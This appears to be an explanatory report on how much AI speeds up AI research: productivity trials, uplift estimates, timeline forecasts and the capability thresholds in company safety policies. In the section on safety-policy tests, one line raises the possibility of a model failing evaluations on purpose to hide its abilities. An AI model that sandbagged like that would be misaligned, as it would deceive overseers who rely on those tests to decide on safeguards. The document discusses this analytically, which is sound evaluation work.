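Nobody has measured the exponents well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guesses that a fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, gives 2.1 times. Compute is growing too, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that growth raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6 each year without help from AI.

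### Trials with real developers

The formulas need a measured uplift, and the most direct way to get one is a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had described the tasks beforehand, producing more code with AI or splitting the work into smaller pieces could not inflate the results. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

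The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they thought it had saved them 20% of their time.

This result fits the benchmarks better than it first appears to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks took contractors new to the code. If these developers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as the engineers were on METR's own code, their two-hour tasks would have taken a contractor 10 to 36 hours. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the model would have passed only 4–12% of such tasks. This is only a rough explanation, because the developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing whole tasks over. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five.

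METR ran another study starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

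Some developers declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

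Leaving even one task out of a trial can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 hours with AI, so the developer is 2.1 times as fast with AI. Without the long task, the measured speed-up is only 1.1 times. METR thought the bias was limited because the selection affected a minority of tasks, but this limits the bias much less if those tasks are the large ones.

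The 2.1 could also be too high, since the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the long task without AI.

### Speed and value

That problem led METR to separate speed from value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more useful a person's whole output is because of AI. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed, but the median reported increase in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on how the question was worded.

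AI can speed up a researcher's work by much more than it raises the value of that work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on an analysis. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is working three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the analysis, the week's work is worth only 20% more than before.

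Value is the better measure for forecasting AI research acceleration, but it is harder for people to estimate. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, about when METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the developers in the trial had also believed that AI made them faster. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about that result, reported the lowest gains of any group surveyed.

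The largest claims look especially doubtful. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

### One fixed research task

In its November experiment, METR avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script. It randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the final results of those with Opus 4.6, so the speed-up was 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times.

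This compares two AI models, so it measures the uplift from a better model rather than the total uplift from AI. Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, it measures time saved, not how much better the final result is. The task was also almost ideal for an agent, because the agent could check its score at any moment.

If tasks like this made up 60% of researchers' hours and Fable 5 helped with nothing else, researchers would be 1.4 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. If labour and compute have equal weight in AI progress, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. That is still a large effect for switching between two models released within the same year. METR calls the experiment a pilot. The obvious next step is to repeat it with research tasks that have no running score.

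### From Anthropic's code to its researchers

Kwa's estimate is based on the eightfold rise in code merged per contributor at Anthropic, rather than on trials or self-reports. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, this rise implies an uplift of about 2.8 times.

The bottleneck formula can't produce an eightfold rise in code because it assumes that each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of researchers' time and then became instant, they could do twice as much of everything else and would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that code and other work must be partly interchangeable. For example, a researcher can run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The other possibility is that much of the new code adds little to research.

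Kwa tested how much the answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other:

| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the basic calculation) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
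| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become far faster to produce eight times as much of it, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same output. The share of time researchers spend coding would show which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI tracks how its researchers spend their time, and Anthropic could publish the same information.

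Kwa's result depends much more on the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With a share of 30% instead of 50%, the uplift falls to 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9 times, and with 70% it rises to 4.3 times. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of the answers people gave.

The estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa argues that wordier code can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 8 times the old level. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with the rest, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

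The objection that some of the code is barely useful is harder to answer. Kwa mentions a colleague at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way best advances research. But writing code with agents is fun, so they may do more of it than they should. Anthropic also sells software, and code for its products can count towards the eightfold rise without making research faster.

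Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely and gives 2.5 as a central estimate for coding agents alone. The calculated uplift of 2.8 leaves out any help with non-coding work. If AI also made that half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise to 3.2.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled and works backward to how much faster the researchers must have become to produce that doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The inference has four steps.

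1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
2. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Since training compute isn't growing faster, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has sped up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
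4. The easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work than the last. After months of faster progress, researchers need an even larger uplift to keep up the pace. Cotra puts it at about 10 times.

To illustrate the second step, suppose training compute and algorithms each used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps contributing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If compute had supplied only a third, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

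Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. They think, read and type ten times faster, but their experiments still run at normal speed. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the squaring in the third step is a good reason to agree. The table below applies the first three steps to METR's various estimates of the change in pace, as Lorica lists them, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration and training compute for half of earlier progress:

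| Pace of progress compared with before | Part due to AI alone | Algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |

The result ranges from an uplift people would hardly notice to one larger than Anthropic's employees report. The data behind the first column won't narrow this range soon, since METR says much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

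Cotra notes that the calculated 10 is close to the 12 from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. The match only weakly supports the estimate, because in METR's survey the people who reported tenfold gains in value were the least convincing. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed on tasks they now do with AI, their gain in value could be much lower than 12.

Kwa's 2.8 and Cotra's 10 are closer than they look. Under Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's figure implies that algorithmic progress is 2.83^0.5 ≈ 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is nearly the same as AI's part of the acceleration in the 1.4 row. Kwa's figure comes from the spring and covers only coding, so a higher uplift by October would not be surprising, but it would have to be more than three times as high to reach 10.

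The two also disagree about how much labour matters. Using Greenblatt's formula, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace of research. Cotra's figure is between 4 and 9, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's is lower because Greenblatt's formula gives labour a slightly larger exponent and has no separate step for training compute. If a company reports only that its researchers are four times as productive, readers can't tell whether its pace of progress has doubled or risen by half.

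Cotra's tenfold figure also isn't evidence that progress has doubled, because it's based on that assumption. Kwa's estimate is a more useful check, since code output doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

### What a score can say about speed

A US export-control directive inadvertently allowed a direct test of whether a higher-scoring model gets more work done. The directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

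Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Fable 5 users didn't slow down when it was suspended, proposing 5.0 changes a day, compared with 4.8 before it came out and 5.2 after it returned. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

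Hua's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Even before Fable 5 existed, about 93% of its eventual users' changes were accepted within a week, so the rate could hardly rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change also accepted it 95% of the time. A count of accepted changes also gives a fixed typo the same weight as a month-long redesign. Developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost access, and after access returned they named it in only 27% of their changes.

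The study still makes it hard to argue that every gain on a coding benchmark speeds up ordinary programming. It is compatible with METR's pilot, where Fable 5 made people 1.8 times as fast, because METR used a demanding problem with a precise score and compared Fable 5 with a model older than Opus 4.8. Both models in Hua's study could probably make most everyday changes, and a better model saves little time on work that the previous one could already do.

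We can therefore learn more about research speed from a low benchmark score than from a high one. If models fail nearly every task of a kind that takes 40% of researchers' time, and research needs that work in fixed proportion to the rest, AI can't make the researchers more than 2.5 times as fast. But the proportion may not be fixed, because researchers may find ways to do less of that work, as Kwa thinks they have at Anthropic.

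A high benchmark score is not enough to predict how much a model will speed up research. Suppose two companies use the same model, which passes 95% of well-specified coding tasks and makes that work four times as fast, counting the time spent on instructions and checking. This work takes up 60% of researchers' time at the first company and 30% at the second. Overall, researchers become 1.8 times as fast at the first company and 1.3 times as fast at the second. If labour and compute contribute equally to progress, progress speeds up by about 35% and 14%, respectively. To predict either figure, a forecaster would need the company's records of how researchers spend their time and how long their experiments wait for computing power.

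## Forecasts built on benchmark trends

Many forecasts of AI research automation extend the trend in METR's time horizon, because benchmark results are public and few forecasters can see how an AI company's researchers spend their time. Each forecast depends on four assumptions: the current horizon, the horizon at which AI can take over the work, the curve between the two, and the adjustment for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

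If horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, the calculation is short:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(target horizon × gap / today's horizon)

If today's horizon is 16 hours, the most that METR could measure reliably in May 2026, it has to grow 10.4-fold to reach a working month of 167 hours. That is log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings, which take 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 24 months if it doubles every seven.

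The calculation so far assumes a gap of 1, meaning that a model has the same time horizon on real work as on the benchmark. Naam estimated that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as horizons on OpenAI's internal work, though this estimate is disputed. If that ratio stays constant, a model needs a benchmark horizon of 33 × 167 ≈ 5,500 hours before it can do a month (167 hours) of real work. This adds log₂(33) ≈ 5 doublings, which lengthens the wait to 30 months at the faster rate or 59 months at the slower one.

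The method fails if the gap between the benchmark horizon and the real-work horizon grows. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months but the real-work horizon doubles every five, roughly the rate implied by OpenAI's published success rates. After 30 months, the forecast would predict that models can do a month of real work, but they could do only about 32 hours. The forecaster would have to extend the real-work trend to get the date right, and the benchmark would add nothing to the forecast.

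OpenAI's figures allow a crude forecast of when models will reach a 50% horizon of one working month. They implied a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, which is 6.2 doublings short. If each doubling takes five months, models would get there around mid-2029, but this trend is based on only two data points.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

A one-month time horizon is a convenient target, but nobody has shown that a model that reaches it could replace a researcher. The best-known forecasts choose their targets in different ways.

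*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027. Its timelines forecast used benchmarks in two ways. One method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". The other estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining difference between RE-Bench and real engineering. METR's data supplied the starting point and the recent growth rate, but the forecasters had to judge what horizon a superhuman coder would need, whether growth would speed up, and how long each remaining difference would take to overcome.

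2027 was the forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one, though readers often took it as the date the forecasters expected. Their medians were somewhat later because the predicted milestone can arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model*. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, and accounts for AI speeding up research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

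In this model, the forecaster picks a time horizon for the Automated Coder, and a curve relating past horizons to effective compute converts that horizon into the amount of effective compute required. The simulation then gives the date when effective compute reaches that amount. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

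By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost much of their confidence in the horizon. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

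Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

At five months per doubling, reaching the required uplift of 20 takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the figure in the full model, adds only three or four months. The estimate of today's uplift affects the date far more. Using 4, the average from Anthropic's April staff survey, moves the date to September 2027, while using 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, moves it to spring 2030.

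A forecaster using the time horizon has a fairly good measurement of where models are now but has to guess the target. The target for uplift is clearer, but its current level is uncertain because nobody has measured it well inside an AI company.

The August model also has a version that uses AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three versions, which is mildly reassuring. But he chose the uncertain inputs for each, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

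Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, were much further apart:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three built the model together and had the same data, but their medians span more than two years. Lifland adds time to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks was the better forecast.

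### A model without time horizons

Kwa built a simpler alternative in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and a larger β makes further improvements harder to find.

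The second equation converts capability into the share of tasks that AI can automate. C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. σ is the same S-shaped function that the capability indexes use, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The two inputs that affect the date most are β and the speed of automation, v. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67. Kwa estimates that software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 73% takes between 7 and 20 months.

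Kwa's model does not use any benchmark score directly. Kwa left out time horizons because changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought the horizon was too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value.

The simpler model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses" and puts little weight on the exact date. Checking the model against the past probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. But experiments could improve the inputs. Controlled trials of uplift would help estimate what share of research AI now automates, and repeating them with newer models would show how fast that share is growing.

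### Whether growth speeds up or slows down

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons is that an AI able to do every software job people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than that. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth would speed up, which could be long after horizons pass the lengths that matter for a forecast.

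Another argument is that long projects consist of shorter ones. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project splits fairly well. If every long project split cleanly, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Time horizons would then rise sharply once they reached about two weeks of work.

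Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller tasks will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can keep far more detailed records than human teams have the patience for, so the approach may work for a lot of software.

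The third reason is feedback. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further.

The argument for a slowdown is that companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. The online post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster growth since 2024 to companies rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. When it takes up 1% of a company's training compute, the company can expand it tenfold by taking resources from elsewhere. Once it takes up half, the company can only double it that way. After that, it can grow no faster than total compute. The post therefore expected the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to seven in 2026 or 2027.

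METR's November 2026 results show no such slowdown yet, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months. But in the worked example with a 33-fold gap, the wait would grow from 30 months to 48 if the doubling time rose to seven months after the first year.

Even a gradual change in the growth rate has a large effect on distant targets. In the table below, today's horizon is 16 hours and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more:

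| Target | 10% less each time | The same | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, no gap | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| One working month, 33-fold gap | 21 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| One working year, 33-fold gap | 26 months | 43 months | 77 months |

The three curves reach a month of benchmark work within three months of each other, but the slowest takes three times as long as the fastest to reach a year of real work. In the left-hand column, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so it reaches any target in less than three years.

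### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of the horizon itself are the easiest to check. In late 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours at the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Only ten people answered one question, and only twelve answered the other.

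At its 2019–2025 growth rate, the time horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite at least some of the time. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

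If the second-hand figure of about 40 hours for recent models is right, the January forecast was too low and the March revision looks too high. But that figure comes from METR's new task set, and Cotra's forecasts were for tasks like those in the old set.

The horizon also depends heavily on the type of software task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt also raised the estimated probability of full AI research automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. A year earlier, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt had thought that automation before 2028 would probably require an advance that broke the existing trends.

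In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the dated predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The uplift from AI in software research was behind the prediction, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial uplift.

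How well the time-horizon forecast held up depends on which curve is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error. Performance on real work lagged much further behind. Naam estimates that the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal one. That gap would add almost seven doublings to a forecast instead of five.

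Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

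These checks cover benchmark scores, revenue and other early signs. Nobody can yet check whether the chosen target corresponds to automation, and the forecasts differ most on this point.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic let forecasters start from an estimate of how much AI had already sped up research, rather than extend a benchmark trend to predict when it would. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published revised forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

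They focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
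| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them and gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

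The earliest date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so keeping only the runs that match discards almost all of them, and the median comes from the unusual few that remain. The forecasters also tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, which made the predicted dates later. They reached no firm conclusions about why the model had been wrong, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

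The 1.7 figure is also less certain than the benchmark trend behind it. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, points out that METR published much less evidence for AI's 80% share of the acceleration than for the acceleration itself. If something else caused the acceleration, there is less reason to expect progress to keep speeding up as AI improves. Tadepalli, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

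In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario, based on an average of many measures, including benchmarks and revenue. In November, they looked only at AI's effect on the pace of progress and calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who doubts METR's 80% figure has little reason to prefer the November comparison.

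Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This forecast is more reasonable than one of early 2027, because most of the update's methods give dates in the second half of that year or later.

### The choice that moves the date most

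The estimate of today's time horizon affects the forecast least, although people argue about it the most. If METR's figure is twice the true one, the forecast shifts by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the recent rate. Raising the target from a working month to a working year adds 13 months. Reducing the assumed gap between benchmark tasks and real work from 33-fold to threefold subtracts about 12 months.

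These forecasts depend most on the growth curve. In the worked example with a 33-fold gap, using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 adds 29 months. In the AI Futures Model, changing a single parameter for the shape of the curve can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by 21 years. Moss found that four quite different curves fitted METR's data about equally well, so past horizons don't show which shape is right. A forecast also needs the curve for real work, and OpenAI's public record of that covers only a few months.

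## Benchmarks as triggers in company safety policies

AI companies also use benchmarks to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. Several have published safety policies that list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do once a model has one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover AI that improves AI. It quotes Google DeepMind's concern about "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

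A company applying a safety policy has to decide, often within weeks, whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, whereas a forecaster can give a range of dates and revise it a few months later.

### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A low score on a task such as speeding up a fine-tuning script can rule out research automation, because an AI that could replace a research team could surely also speed up the script. But a model that does speed it up may still be unable to choose a research question or notice a misleading result, so a high score doesn't show that it can automate research.

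Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate AI research. A model with that ability would pass the evaluator's tests 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 35%

If it fails, the same calculation gives 0.7%. Now suppose the tests are nearly saturated, so that models without the ability pass 90% of the time:

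| | Hard tests | Nearly saturated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability after a pass | 35% | 10% |
| Chance of the ability after a fail | 0.7% | 5% |

About nine in ten models pass a nearly saturated test, so a pass isn't evidence that the model has the ability. It only means the company can no longer rule the ability out.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model could also fail on purpose, and its low score would then not show that it lacks the capability.

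In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

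### What the three policies count as crossing the line

The wording below comes from the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, and from the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Policy | Threshold based on ability | Threshold based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly due in large part to automation |
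| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the equivalent of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

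Anthropic's threshold is met if either condition holds. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be far from the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level. Google DeepMind's wording on pace requires that the acceleration has already happened, whereas Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects.

None of these thresholds is a benchmark score. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on tests such as RE-Bench and assesses a model more closely if it reaches one. OpenAI uses automated tests as a first indication and can follow them with deeper investigations by experts. An internal safety group then makes a recommendation. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 and required itself instead to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or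 trigger safeguards too early, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. To achieve that growth in one year with compute still tripling, a company would need to make its algorithms 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would take three years at the old rate.

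The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown. For example, if rising costs would have halved the pace of progress and AI restores it, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so the trend gives no reason to expect acceleration. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

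### When the tests ran out

In early 2026, Anthropic still used a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that passed 97% of its runs on RE-Bench, had not crossed it. But the company warned that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

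In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who had used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

METR objected partly to the survey's design, citing its small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If none of 15 respondents thinks the model could replace a junior researcher, the share among all employees could still be as high as 18%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Surveying more people would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't help if employees generally misjudge what AI does for them, as developers in METR's first trial did.

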